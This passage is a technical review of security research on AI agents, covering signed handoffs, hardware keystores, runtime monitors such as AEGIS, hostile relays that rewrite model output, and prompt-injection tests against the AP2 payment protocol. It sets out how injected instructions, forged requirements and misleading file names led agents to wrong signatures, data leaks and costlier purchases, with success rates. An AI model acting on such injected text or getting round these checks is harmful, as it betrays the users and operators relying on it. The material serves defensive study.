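An owner first registers with the Provider as a verified human and then registers an agent. The owner supplies the agent's address, a TLS certificate, a long-term access key and a batch of one-time keys, and signs the address and the keys. The owner also writes a contact policy, which states who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each may use. If several rules match, the most specific one applies. In an example from Syros and colleagues, the rules that match Alice's calendar agent allow 15, 10 and 25 keys, and the agent gets 15 because that rule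 names it exactly.

Suppose customer-service agent A wants to send refund requests to payment agent B:

1. A asks the Provider for access to B. The Provider checks B's contact policy and how many keys A has left, then sends A the address and certificates of B and a single one-time key.
2. A verifies the signatures that B's owner made on this information.
3. A and B open a mutual TLS connection. A presents the one-time key, along with the Provider's signature on A's own registration.
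4. A and B each compute the same secret.
5. B creates an access token that contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and A's public access key. B encrypts the token with the shared secret and sends it to A.
6. A attaches the token to every request. When the token expires or reaches its limit, A starts again at step 1.

Step 4 uses Diffie–Hellman key exchange. A has a private access key x and has published gˣ mod p, where g and p are public numbers and p is a large prime. The one-time key is a similar pair, y and gʸ mod p, and B keeps y secret. A computes (gʸ)ˣ mod p and B computes (gˣ)ʸ mod p, so both get gˣʸ mod p. An eavesdropper who knows only the public halves cannot feasibly compute this value.

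SAGA uses signatures for registrations and one-time keys. A sends the refund requests over TLS with a token but doesn't sign them, so B has no lasting proof of what A asked for.

Syros and colleagues implemented eight attacks:

| What the attacker tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Connecting without a valid TLS certificate | The connection fails |
| Connecting without a one-time key or token | B ends the session |
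| Using an expired or used-up token | B rejects it |
| Presenting another agent's registration signature | The signature does not match the attacker's details |
| Using a token that B issued to another agent | The access key in the token does not match |
| Contacting B against its contact policy | The Provider refuses to issue a one-time key |
| Registering copies of itself | The Provider requires a verified human |
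| Using a valid token | B accepts requests until the token expires or reaches its limit |

The seven blocked attacks confirm that the software enforces SAGA's rules, provided that TLS, the cryptography and the human verification all hold. Syros and colleagues also assume that the Provider follows the protocol, so the tests do not cover a dishonest Provider. If A were hijacked, it would use the valid-token attack, which SAGA limits but does not prevent.

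The limit on each token also determines most of SAGA's cost. Write m for the number of requests, Q for the number that each token allows, r for the time a round trip to the Provider takes and t for the time spent on cryptography. The total overhead is then

(r + t) × ⌈m / Q⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Syros and colleagues measured t as 7 milliseconds. If r is 150 milliseconds, which is plausible between continents, 100 requests have these overheads:

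| Requests per token | Trips to the Provider | Total overhead | Overhead per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15.7 s | 157 ms |
| 10 | 10 | 1.57 s | 15.7 ms |
| 100 | 1 | 0.157 s | 1.57 ms |

Distance therefore adds much more delay than cryptography, and both delays are small compared with the time a language model needs. Syros and colleagues estimated that with agents in Asia and Europe, a Provider on the US west coast and ten requests per token, SAGA adds 0.165 seconds to an email task of about 28 seconds, or roughly 0.6%.

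With a larger quota, an agent contacts the Provider less often, but a hijacked agent can do more before it needs a new key. If A asks for $200 each time and B makes no other checks, a quota of ten exposes $2,000 per token. With 15 one-time keys, A could send 150 requests totaling $30,000 before running out, unless someone noticed and blocked it. A quota of one seems sensible for payments because a wrong refund is much worse than an extra 157 milliseconds per request. A larger quota makes more sense for agents that exchange many low-stakes messages.

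### A hardware keystore for signing

SAGA assumes that private keys stay secret. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* describes a system that keeps the key inside a device such as a smart card or a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. The device generates the key, accepts data to sign and returns only the signature, so the private key is never in the host computer's memory.

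The agent can still ask the device to sign the wrong thing. The system therefore puts four layers of checks in front of the hardware, which is the fifth layer:

1. The operator registers the agent and the keystore, so that an unknown program cannot start a session.
2. A session modelled on SAGA limits the number of signatures and records the user's original request before the agent reads any outside material.
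3. Conventional code checks that the agent may use the requested function and has signatures left. It also compares the document's hash with a hash that the operator committed in advance, and marks sessions in which the agent has fetched a web page.
4. A second language model judges whether the signing request fits the user's original request.
5. The hardware signs.

The committed hash gives the strongest protection. An operator who has already approved a software patch can register its hash before the agent starts, and the system will then not sign any other file. But if the agent has to write the patch itself, nobody can compute the hash in advance, so the system prompts a human to approve the signature.

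The main attack test combined three ordinary tasks with four attack goals, using planted instructions based on an existing benchmark's template. Running each combination four times on each of three models gave 144 trials. Both the protected and the unprotected agents had a prompt telling them to follow all instructions, so that the models' own resistance to the attacks would not hide the effect of the defences. Without the full system, 26 attacks (18.1%) succeeded, compared with none when it was in place.

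In 108 of the unprotected trials, the key was in the keystore but the four layers of checks were off, and attackers got a signature on the wrong document 18 times. In the other 36, the key was in an ordinary file, and the agent revealed it 8 times. Moving the key into a keystore prevents theft, but a hijacked agent can still misuse the key. These tests used a software emulator instead of a physical device, though the system's functional tests also passed on a real TPM.

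The language model in the fourth layer was unreliable. With the hash check and human approval switched off, attackers tried to replace the expected contract with another file. When that file had a neutral, unrelated name, the model stopped every attack in 60 trials, whereas 90% of attacks succeeded with the model off. When the name resembled a later version of the contract, the model stopped none in another 60 trials. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* reports this failure prominently and concludes that the security must come from the committed hash or from human approval.

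The experiments give much stronger evidence for the hash than for human approval. In the attack trials that relied on human approval, nobody answered the requests, and the system treated silence as refusal. In the harmless trials, the software approved the requests automatically. Neither set of trials shows whether a busy operator would notice the wrong file, and the IsolateGPT tests have the same gap. The system also doesn't limit how many approval requests an operator receives, so an attacker might wear the operator down.

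Physical hardware is also slow. A signature with the deterministic checks took about 10 milliseconds on the emulator and 350 on the TPM, and the judging model added roughly a second. With 20 agents, the average delay was 0.17 seconds on the emulator and 31 seconds on the TPM, where 67 of 100 requests failed because the agents ran out of quota or their tokens expired while they waited. The system failed closed, so the delays blocked legitimate work but did not produce wrong signatures.

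### Governable AI and separate hardware

The keystore checks requests for signatures, while *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking everything an AI does to a physical system such as a car. The AI has no direct connection to the steering or brakes. It sends commands to a separate computer, which passes on only those that its rules allow.

If the AI orders a steering angle that is too sharp for the current speed, the rule module can reduce it to the permitted maximum. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the module sends the car rectify(c, r, s), where c is the AI's command, r is the set of rules and s is the state of the car. The result may be the original command, a safer one or an instruction to do nothing. The separate computer reads the sensors itself, so the AI can't get approval for a dangerous turn by misreporting the speed.

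Signatures protect the rules from unauthorised changes. To update the rules, an authorised person plugs a USB key into a signing terminal that has no network connection. A chip in the USB key signs a hash of the new rules, and the rule module verifies the signature before loading them. The designers can also require several people to sign. When the computer starts, a TPM-based process verifies the operating system and the rule module, and refuses to load an altered version of either.

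Wang and colleagues assume an extremely capable and hostile AI that knows every detail of the design. They list nine ways in which the system could fail, including flawed rules, stolen keys and commands that bypass the rule module, and argue that the design or its assumptions rule out each one. They also present a formal proof and report that a prototype enforced its rules in high-stakes scenarios. One premise of the proof is that an adequate set of rules exists. In simplified form, there is some q such that

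rectify(c, q, s) ∈ Acceptable(s) for every command c and state s.

The proof therefore covers whether an AI can get around the rules, and assumes that people can write good ones. That assumption may be reasonable for steering angles, but good rules are harder to write for refunds. A rule can cap a refund at $200, but the payment system has no sensor that can detect whether the parcel arrived.

The argument about the operating system is weaker. Wang and colleagues treat verification at start-up as enough to prevent the AI from compromising the system, but the signature shows only that the computer loaded the approved version. If that version has a flaw that a hostile command can exploit while the system is running, the signature will still be valid. They assume the AI knows every vulnerability, and such an AI would look for this kind of flaw. Their case is stronger for the rule module, which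 they keep small and simple enough for exhaustive testing and formal verification.

Similar ideas appeared earlier in AI safety. A 2022 forum proposal would have placed an untrusted AI behind separate hardware for approval and encryption.

Hardware adds two protections to these designs. A key chip can sign without revealing its key, even to an attacker who can read all the host's memory, and a separate computer gives a hijacked AI fewer ways to reach the thing it controls. But the designers have to assume that the hardware works correctly and that nobody tampers with it. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks, and the keystore design excludes both physical attacks and a compromised operating-system kernel. The kernel exclusion matters because the keystore's checks run as ordinary software on the host, so an attacker who controls the kernel might skip them and send requests straight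 to the chip.

### AEGIS

A hijacked agent can also do a lot of damage without asking for a signature or sending a message to another agent. On a supercomputer, for example, an agent with valid credentials may be able to read another project's files and send them to an outside server. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built a system called AEGIS to detect this. Attestation traditionally means evidence about the state of a machine, often backed by a security chip. AEGIS instead collects signed evidence about an agent's behaviour, and it does so in software:

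1. Before a job starts, a signed profile lists the files, network addresses and tools that the agent may use, and how much data it may move.
2. Probes in the operating system's kernel record when the agent opens files, starts programs or connects to the network.
3. Once a second, a program on the same machine signs the record and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the record with the profile. It also looks for cases in which one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, which may be a hidden way of passing data.
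5. If the verifier finds a violation, the supercomputer's job scheduler can slow the job, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it or end it.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four attacks: hostile instructions in shared data, hostile text in a temporary folder used by several people's jobs, a compromised tool, and two agents that cooperated to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after about half a second. That delay mostly reflects the set-up, because they started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With a ten-second interval, detection took five seconds.

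By the time AEGIS detected the attacks, the agents had sent between 50 and 519 bytes. This is a tiny part of a scientific dataset, but it is enough to hold a 256-bit cryptographic key, which is 32 bytes long. AEGIS is therefore better at stopping bulk theft than at protecting short secrets, which need a check before the data is sent.

AEGIS had low overhead. Its verifier used about 0.04% of processor time at the one-second interval. The probes slowed a program that did nothing but read files by 28%, though ordinary programs spend much less of their time reading files. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show how often false alarms would occur on a busy machine. The design depends on a trustworthy kernel, evidence collector and scheduler, so it offers no protection against an attacker who controls any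 of them.

### Attacks chosen by a system's own designers

Li and colleagues also repeated their tests with four detection mechanisms switched off, one at a time. Each time, exactly one of the four attacks got through. This shows that every mechanism was useful, but also that the defences closely matched the attacks. The 100% detection rate means that AEGIS catches four attacks for which it has suitable mechanisms. It is little evidence of how AEGIS would handle a different kind of attack.

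Tests like these are useful for checking whether software does what its designers intended. They also allow a fair comparison when the same attacks are run with and without a defence, as in the IsolateGPT and keystore experiments. But they can't establish how often a determined attacker would succeed, because such an attacker would study the defence and change the attack. In the keystore experiment, for example, changing a file name took the judging model from blocking every attack to blocking none.

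A large number of trials is weaker evidence when the trials repeat a few attacks. With the keystore, attacks succeeded in 0 of 144 trials, and the reported 95% confidence interval extends to 2.6%. But those trials repeat only 12 combinations of task and attack goal across three models. The interval applies to more runs of similar attacks, and an attack with a different goal could have a much higher success rate.

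About two-thirds of the attacks used to test IsolateGPT came from an outside benchmark, which removed some of the designers' influence over the test. But the benchmark's creators weren't trying to defeat IsolateGPT, so they didn't include attacks such as a request worded to persuade the user to ignore the warning. The conference that published IsolateGPT also had evaluators reproduce its results, which makes the measurements more credible but doesn't add any new attacks.

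The evidence is strongest for simple checks in conventional code. A file that differs from the approved one fails the hash comparison no matter how the attacker produced it, so testers don't need to have tried the right attacks to be confident in that check. They can learn more by looking for ways around it, such as a second route to the signing key or an operator who approves requests without reading them.

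## Experiments on forged, altered and wrongly signed messages

In experiments, signature checks reliably stop forged and altered messages, but they do almost nothing when an attacker misleads an agent before anyone signs its message.

### Eight malicious messages

In *Agent Transfer Protocol*, Qiu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a messaging system for agents that works much like email. Each agent has an address at its organisation's domain, and the organisation runs a server for all its agents. The sending server authenticates the agent, signs the whole message with the domain's key and delivers it to the receiving organisation's server. That server verifies the message and stores it until the recipient collects it. Each domain publishes its public key in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names.

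Qiu and colleagues sent the receiving server eight types of malicious message, each designed to break only one rule:

| Malicious message | Check that rejected it |
|---|---|
| Signature made with a random key | Signature |
| Genuine message with altered content | Signature |
| Valid signature made with another domain's key | Match between the key and the sender's domain |
| Message from an unapproved network address | List of approved addresses |
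| Same, with forged headers that give a false address | List of approved addresses |
| Copy of a message already accepted | List of used nonces |
| Message dated 600 seconds in the past | Time window |
| Message dated 600 seconds in the future | Time window |

They sent each one three times. The intended check rejected it every time, and no malicious message reached an inbox.

An attacker who owns evil.example can publish a real key there and use it to sign a message that claims to come from an agent at another domain. The signature is valid, and the server rejects the message only because it also checks that the key's domain matches the domain in the sender's address. Without this check, anyone with a domain could impersonate agents at any other domain.

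Qiu and colleagues note that passing these tests doesn't prove the protocol secure in general. They also trust DNS and the people who run the two domains' servers. Since one key signs for a whole domain, the signature shows which organisation sent a message, but the receiver has to trust that organisation to identify the agent that wrote it. A hijacked agent with a working login would get a valid domain signature on anything it sent.

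### Relays that rewrite a model's response

Tampering in transit can also happen between an agent and the language model that drives it. Many coding agents let users send model traffic through a relay, which users often do to save money or get around regional restrictions. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes running such relays inside attested hardware, explains that the relay holds every prompt, response and tool call in readable form while it handles a request. The agent can't verify that the response it receives is the one the model sent. TLS doesn't prevent tampering by the relay because its protection ends there.

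*Rewriting the Response Path* measured what a dishonest relay could do from this position. The researchers ran their own relay on widely used relay software and had it change the part of a response that the agent would execute. One experiment used real bug fixes from Django, a framework for building websites. The altered patches were meant to fix the bug while adding a security flaw. The patched code failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of runs with tampering, compared with 10.5% of runs without it.

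A larger experiment used APPS, a collection of programming exercises. The relay weakened security in 72.6% of all tasks, and in 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests. Tampering lowered the share of solutions that passed only slightly, from 65.4% to 62.4%, so a developer who relied on those tests would have had almost no evidence that the code was untouched.

The Django figure covers only the 12 of 18 issues where the researchers could reliably force such an edit, so a dishonest relay that handled arbitrary work would probably succeed less often. A better model wouldn't solve the problem, because the relay makes its change after the model has finished. The best tool for detecting suspicious content caught only 30% of the altered APPS solutions, because the altered code was valid and looked plausible.

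The researchers' defence, called sign-c, authenticates the origin of an action instead of evaluating its content. A program at the model provider's end signs the tool calls, and a program beside the agent verifies the signatures before the agent acts. Because a relay could remove a signature, the agent's program treats a missing one as a failure if the provider is listed as signing its calls. The program must receive this listing and the provider's key in advance, through a channel that the relay doesn't control.

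Sign-c rejected every altered response. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as banking and travel booking, it cut the relay's success rate from 74.6% to zero and accepted all 694 unaltered responses. Its median delay was about 3 milliseconds, compared with nearly 18 seconds for the model itself.

The zero false-alarm rate may not hold for other kinds of honest traffic. The test included reordered fields and changed spacing, but not streamed replies that a relay had reassembled or responses translated from one provider's format to another's. The researchers also ran the signing program themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that model providers are willing to run it. The signature covers only structured tool calls, so it doesn't protect agents that execute code from the free text of a response.

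### Majority voting without keys

In *MIRROR* (2026), Lun, Kolte and colleagues tried to prevent tampering in transit without giving agents any keys. The sender uses five routes. Three carry the message and its hash, and the other two carry only the hash. The receiver accepts the message if the hashes from at least three routes match.

The attack never succeeded with one or two routes compromised and always succeeded with three or more. Lun and colleagues say that this follows from the design and mainly shows that their software works. The experiment did not test the more important question of whether an attacker who controls one route can easily get the others, for example because the same company runs them all, since all five routes led to one shared service.

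The experiments also tested a defense in which a language model judged whether each message looked tampered with. It stopped nearly all the attacks in the main comparison, but in one configuration it blocked 44.2% of harmless outputs. The experiments didn't compare voting with digital signatures. In principle, signatures have the advantage of exposing tampering even if an attacker controls every route, but someone has to manage the keys.

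### How "Signed but Not Safe" tested a chain of agents

*Signed but Not Safe* goes further than these experiments by measuring what signatures contribute when agents hand work to one another. In its test system, an orchestrator reads the user's request and writes a handoff. Two workers see the handoff but not the request, and each proposes part of the decision. A merger combines their proposals into a final decision, which the system commits to unless a check stops it.

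In one task, a company must decide on an IT access request by setting three values, admin_grant, security_review and vendor_vpn, to 0 or 1. The request contains two mandatory requirements:

- If admin_grant is 1, security_review must be 1.
- If security_review is 1, vendor_vpn must be 0.

The requester would also like admin_grant and vendor_vpn to be 1, if the requirements allow. If the second requirement gets lost, an agent that tries to satisfy these wishes will set all three values to 1 and violate that requirement. The researchers built every task so that losing or weakening one particular requirement would give the agents a reason to violate it.

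They compared six ways of handing over the work:

| Handoff | Check on the final decision |
|---|---|
| Free text | None |
| Structured data, with one entry per requirement | None |
| Structured data | A language model |
| Unsigned requirement list | Conventional code |
| Signed requirement list | Conventional code |
| Perfect signed list, supplied by the researchers | Conventional code |

Each item in a requirement list has a word-for-word quotation from the request and a formula that code can evaluate. For the second requirement above, the formula is

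(security_review = 1) → (vendor_vpn = 0),

where the arrow means "only if". The signed version works as follows:

1. The orchestrator's model writes the items.
2. Code drops any item with a malformed formula or a quotation that doesn't appear in the request.
3. Code puts the list in canonical form, adds a task identifier and a nonce, and signs it.
4. Code verifies the signature when the list arrives. If this fails, the system abstains, meaning that it makes no decision.
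5. The workers and the merger produce a decision, and code evaluates every formula.
6. If the decision breaks a formula, the merger gets one chance to correct it. If the new decision also fails, the system abstains.

No model ever has access to the key. The experiments used a shared-key tag instead of a digital signature, but the researchers later repeated all 832 recorded checks with digital signatures and got the same verdicts.

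The main measure was unsafe commitments, which are decisions the system commits to even though they break one of the user's original requirements. A system could score perfectly by refusing every task, so the researchers also counted correct decisions and abstentions. They registered their main hypotheses before running the models, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

The main experiment ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 48 tasks. Two other small models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, completed 36 tasks each, with fewer combinations of handoff and attack.

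### Tampering becomes a denial of service

In the transit-tampering test, a relay weakened or removed a requirement after the orchestrator had written the handoff, for example by turning "must be 0" into advice. With Qwen3-8B and an unsigned list, 79.2% of runs ended in an unsafe commitment. Code checked the final decision, but against the attacker's formula. With a signed list, no runs ended in an unsafe commitment. The other models made unsafe commitments in 50.0% and 91.7% of runs with unsigned lists, and in none with signed lists.

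The zeros are expected, since a changed list can't match its signature. The experiment is more useful for showing how bad the unsigned results are and what happens after the signature check fails. With Qwen3-8B, the signed system completed no tasks. It abstained in 97.9% of runs, and the one remaining run failed for another reason. An attacker who can change a single character in every list can therefore stop all the work, even if they can't alter a decision.

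This is usually a good trade for payments and access rights, where a person can sort out a refusal more easily than a wrong transfer. Refusing also lost very few correct decisions, because only 4.2% of the tampered runs with unsigned lists ended in one. But refusal can be dangerous if a task is urgent, and an attacker may only want to stop the work.

Sign-c also lets a relay refuse to deliver a response, even though the relay can't alter it unnoticed. The user can at least see the refusal and switch to another relay. *Signed but Not Safe* didn't test this kind of recovery and ended the run when the signature check failed.

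Sending signed copies over five routes would force an attacker to block all of them to stop the message. The receiver could accept any copy that verifies, so one honest route would be enough, whereas voting needs three. Neither experiment tested this combination, but the result follows from how the two methods work.

Strict checks can cause messages to be refused even without an attacker. In Qiu and colleagues' system, the receiving server rejects messages more than 300 seconds old, which limits how long the sending server can keep trying. If the receiving server is down, the sending server doubles the wait between attempts, so a message sent at the start of the outage gets its last attempt after about 255 seconds. All messages survived 240-second outages. In each 270-second outage, three or four messages expired, all sent in the first 15 seconds. The sending agent learns of a loss only if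 it asked for an acknowledgement.

Signed lists can also fail the check if an honest intermediary rewrites them. One experiment used a relay that shortened handoffs, partly because requirements can get lost even without an attack. Only 2.1% of signed lists failed the check on arrival. The rate would probably be higher with a relay that summarised more aggressively, because this one was told to preserve the format.

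### Injection before signing

The researchers then moved the attack to before the signature. They added one hostile line to the text that the orchestrator reads. Depending on the template, the line withdrew a requirement, rewrote it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. This is pre-signing corruption through prompt injection, and it caused far more unsafe commitments in all three models:

| Model | Signed list, no attack | Signed list, injection | Unsigned list, injection |
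|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 80.6% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 100% |

Under injection, the signed system made 76 unsafe commitments across the three models. In every case, the code put a valid signature on a list that was already wrong.

In the IT access task, suppose the hostile line says that the requirement about vendor_vpn no longer applies. The orchestrator leaves that requirement out. The code confirms that the quotations in the remaining items are genuine, then signs the list. Nobody changes the list after that, so the signature verifies on arrival. The merger sets vendor_vpn to 1, and the final check finds no formula that forbids it. The system has broken one of the user's requirements even though all of its conventional code worked correctly.

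The quotation check can't fix this. It stops the model from inventing a requirement, but the hostile line is part of the text that the orchestrator received, so an item that quotes it passes. The check also can't catch an omission, because there is no item to check.

The paper attributes the gap between 63.9% and 80.6% with gpt-oss-20b to variation in how the later agents responded. Both versions used identical corrupted lists, so the signature can't have protected anything.

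The attack corrupted the targeted requirement in 62.5% of Qwen3-8B's signed lists, so the model's lower figure doesn't mean that it resisted the attack well. In many of those runs, the decision broke some other requirement and the system abstained instead of making an unsafe commitment. In a small extra test with GPT-5.6-luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, unsafe commitments rose from one of 12 tasks to nine.

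Signed payment mandates have the same weakness, which the attached log records in Ghosh's protocol are meant to reduce.

### What signing and checking each contribute

The signed system differs from an ordinary structured handoff in two ways, because it has both a signature and a code check. The unsigned list makes it possible to separate them, while the perfect list shows how much of the remaining risk comes from the orchestrator's mistakes. These are the rates of unsafe commitments with Qwen3-8B:

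| Handoff | No attack | Transit tampering | False tool result sent to a worker | False note sent to the merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, no check | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Structured, model check | 18.8% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Unsigned list, code check | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed list, code check | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Perfect signed list, code check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

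The signed and unsigned lists did equally well except under tampering in transit, so the signature helped only against that attack. In the last two columns, the attacker left the list unchanged and gave an agent false information about it, such as that a requirement was now only advisory. The signature can't detect this because the list is unaltered. The code check helps because it compares the decision with the original formulas, whatever the agents have been told.

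Most of the improvement without an attacker also came from checking. The unsigned list cut unsafe commitments from 56.2% to 14.6%, but raised the share of correct decisions only from 43.8% to 47.9%. The system mostly replaced wrong decisions with refusals. That is still valuable, but a user who needs an answer gets a correct one only about half the time.

Code checked decisions better than a language model did. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the code check detected 78.7% and the language model 59.0%, even though both had the same list of requirements and the same decision. The code missed some because the list was wrong. Under transit tampering, the language model did poorly because the relay had changed the requirements it was checking against. The code check with an unsigned list did poorly for the same reason.

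With the perfect list of requirements, unsafe commitments fell to zero in every test, so the 14.6% that remained without it came from the orchestrator's errors in extracting requirements. But even with the perfect list and no attack, the system abstained in 39.6% of runs because the agents failed to produce an acceptable decision in two tries.

Only Qwen3-8B benefited from the signed list when there was no attack. With an ordinary structured handoff, gpt-oss-20b made unsafe commitments in 2.8% of runs and gemma-4-12b in 8.3%. With signed lists, these rates were higher, at 11.1% and 16.7%. For gpt-oss-20b, the researchers explain that the code enforced requirements the model had extracted incorrectly. The model also produced no usable list in 22.2% of tasks. For models that already follow requirements well, signed lists are useful mainly against tampering in transit, so an operator who trusts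 every relay might reasonably decide not to use them.

### Checks before the signature

Because the remaining errors came from extraction, the researchers proposed eight rules for what must happen before a list is signed. They turned six of these into a program that either lets the signing go ahead or refuses. It requires that:

- each item has a supporting quotation in the request;
- items marked as mandatory come from the user's own text, not from forwarded material;
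- each item's quotation contains a word of obligation, such as "must" or "never";
- every obligation in the request appears in the list;
- conditions and exceptions stay attached to the requirements they modify;
- the system abstains if any of these checks fails.

The experiments didn't test two of the rules. One would have a person confirm requirements that authorise serious actions, and the other would require storing enough information for others to repeat the checks.

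The researchers applied the program to lists they had already recorded, without running the models again. This was a fair test of the program's effect because the program never edits a list. If it allows a list, the rest of the recorded run stays the same, and if it refuses, the run ends there.

The program blocked all 76 unsafe commitments that had followed an injection. It also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. These percentages overstate how much useful work was lost, because only five of the 34 refused requests would have ended correctly, four of them with Qwen3-8B. Another 16 would have led to unsafe commitments because the orchestrator had made a mistake on its own, and the other 13 would have produced no decision.

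The program didn't succeed just by refusing often. A program that refused at random, at the rate this one refused harmless requests, would have left about 57 of the 76 unsafe commitments in place.

All 76 blocked lists failed the check for missing obligations. This check looks for sentences with words such as "must" and refuses a list if any of those sentences isn't covered by a valid item. Labeling which text came from the user and which was forwarded didn't change any of the results, although the researchers had expected it to help.

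The perfect score is a best case because the attacks used three fixed templates, and the researchers took some of the program's word lists from those same templates. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the program and worded the injection to avoid it. The harmless requests also contained no forwarded material, so the experiment doesn't show how often the program would refuse a request that quoted an ordinary email.

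### Small tasks and one trusted process

All the tasks in *Signed but Not Safe* were synthetic, with three settings and two requirements each. Every requirement could be written as an exact formula, which made scoring reliable but excluded much of what people ask for. Code can check that a refund is under $200, but not that a reply to an angry customer is polite. Checking might help much less with requests like the second.

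The models were also small, with 8 to 20 billion parameters in the main tests, and none was a flagship model. A stronger model might ignore a crude line that claims to withdraw a requirement, so the measured rates could be too high. They could also be too low, because a real attacker could try many wordings and keep the most effective one. The finding that a signature doesn't reveal errors made before signing should still hold, because it doesn't depend on the model.

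The experiment also ran in a single process on one machine. Each agent received different text, but no process boundary or network separated them, so the results are evidence about signatures and checks, not about isolation. The researchers' own code held the key, signed and verified the lists, and decided whether to commit. The researchers assumed this code was sound and didn't test a stolen key, a compromised signer or a faulty verifier.

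## Attack tests on a signed payment protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for AI agents that buy things on a person's behalf. Google announced it in September 2025, released version 0.2 in April 2026 and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2 records each purchase in a chain of signed messages. Its specification and sample code are public, so people other than its designers have been able to choose which attacks to test.

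### Who signs what

AP2 calls its signed records mandates, and its first version had three. An intent mandate authorised a purchase in advance, for when the user would be absent. A cart mandate listed the exact goods and price, and a payment mandate showed the card network that an agent was involved. The user signed the intent and cart mandates, and the merchant also signed the cart mandate as a promise to fulfil the order.

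AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces these with a checkout mandate, which goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which goes to the user's wallet and the card network. Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits, called constraints, on a purchase the agent has not yet found. A closed mandate authorises one specific purchase.

| Signed record | Earlier counterpart | Who signs | What the signature binds |
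|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant's checkout | Merchant-signed cart | Merchant | The goods, prices and terms on offer |
| Open mandates | Intent mandate | User | The constraints, and the key of the agent that may act within them |
| Closed checkout mandate | Cart mandate | User if present, otherwise the agent | A hash of the merchant's checkout |
| Closed payment mandate | Payment mandate | User if present, otherwise the agent | The payment, and a hash of the same checkout |

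A trusted company that provides the agent may also sign in the user's place once the user has approved. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The purchase could then go like this:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with a maximum of $100. The user approves them on a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls, and leaves.
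2. The agent finds the shoes at $95, and the merchant signs a checkout for them.
3. The agent signs closed mandates that contain the hash of this checkout.
4. The wallet, which AP2 calls the credential provider, verifies the payment mandate against the constraints and releases a payment credential.
5. The merchant verifies the checkout mandate against the constraints and its own checkout, and its payment processor takes the money.

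If the user is present, they approve the finished checkout directly, without open mandates. Whether or not the user is present, a changed price or a payment attached to a different checkout would produce a hash that doesn't match. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which covers shops that use the Universal Commerce Protocol, also requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's signature, so that the signature on the mandate covers the merchant's. AP2 also requires conventional code to do all the verification, even for a participant that otherwise relies on a language model.

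### What AP2 claims to prevent

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker, including the user's own shopping agent. One listed threat is prompt injection that makes the agent choose a malicious product or a bad deal. According to the document, the merchant's signature protects the offer from alteration, and the constraints strictly limit the financial and logical damage when an agent chooses badly.

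This is a reasonable position. If conventional code enforces a maximum of $100, the agent can't make a $101 purchase, even when a merchant has completely fooled it. AP2 doesn't guarantee that the user will get the right shoes. But the protection works only if someone has set constraints that cover the harm in question.

To stop an agent from spending the same $100 authorisation several times, AP2 requires the agent not to sign overlapping mandates. Wallets and card networks may reject such mandates but don't have to, so the rule offers little protection if the agent is the attacker.

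### A first test with ten trials

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) describes a small, early test of attacks on AP2. The researchers built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and gave it one task, to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. When they hid an instruction in a product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, compared with none of ten trials without the instruction. In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data, and the agent exposed it twice.

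All the mandates remained valid. Ten trials are enough to show that the attacks can work, but not how often, because two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 51%. Debi and colleagues also measured rankings instead of completed purchases, and they didn't test a defence.

### Three things a product description can corrupt

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran much larger tests on the unmodified sample code for version 0.2. The user was honest. The attacker was a merchant who could write anything in its own product descriptions but had no access to the user's request, the wallet or the model. They grouped the attacks by what the description corrupts:

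| What the attack corrupts | What happens when it succeeds | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Credential lookup | The agent asks the wallet for another user's payment methods | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Cart | The signed cart contains an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Choice of product | The agent recommends a more expensive product because of a false claim | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

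The first two rates are for gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the sample agents' default model, and the third is for its successor, gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The third attack succeeded in only 23.3% of trials on the older model, so no single model had all three rates in the table. Louck and colleagues refined the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds, which raised their success rates from 32% to 90% and from 14% to 56%. The table therefore describes an attacker who has practised on the target model, as a real merchant could.

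Louck and colleagues use the older names for the mandates and describe the wallet as signing the payment mandate. In the version 0.2 specification, the user or the agent signs that mandate and the wallet verifies it. These differences don't affect the results because the attacks mislead the agent before anyone signs.

The credential attack exploits an ordinary access-control fault. In the sample code, the agent gives the wallet an email address, and the wallet returns the payment methods for that address, even if it belongs to someone else. This is another confused deputy problem, and the wallet could prevent it by checking that the address belongs to the logged-in user. The vendor accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug. No mandate could have prevented the attack, because the agent looks up payment methods before there is a cart to sign.

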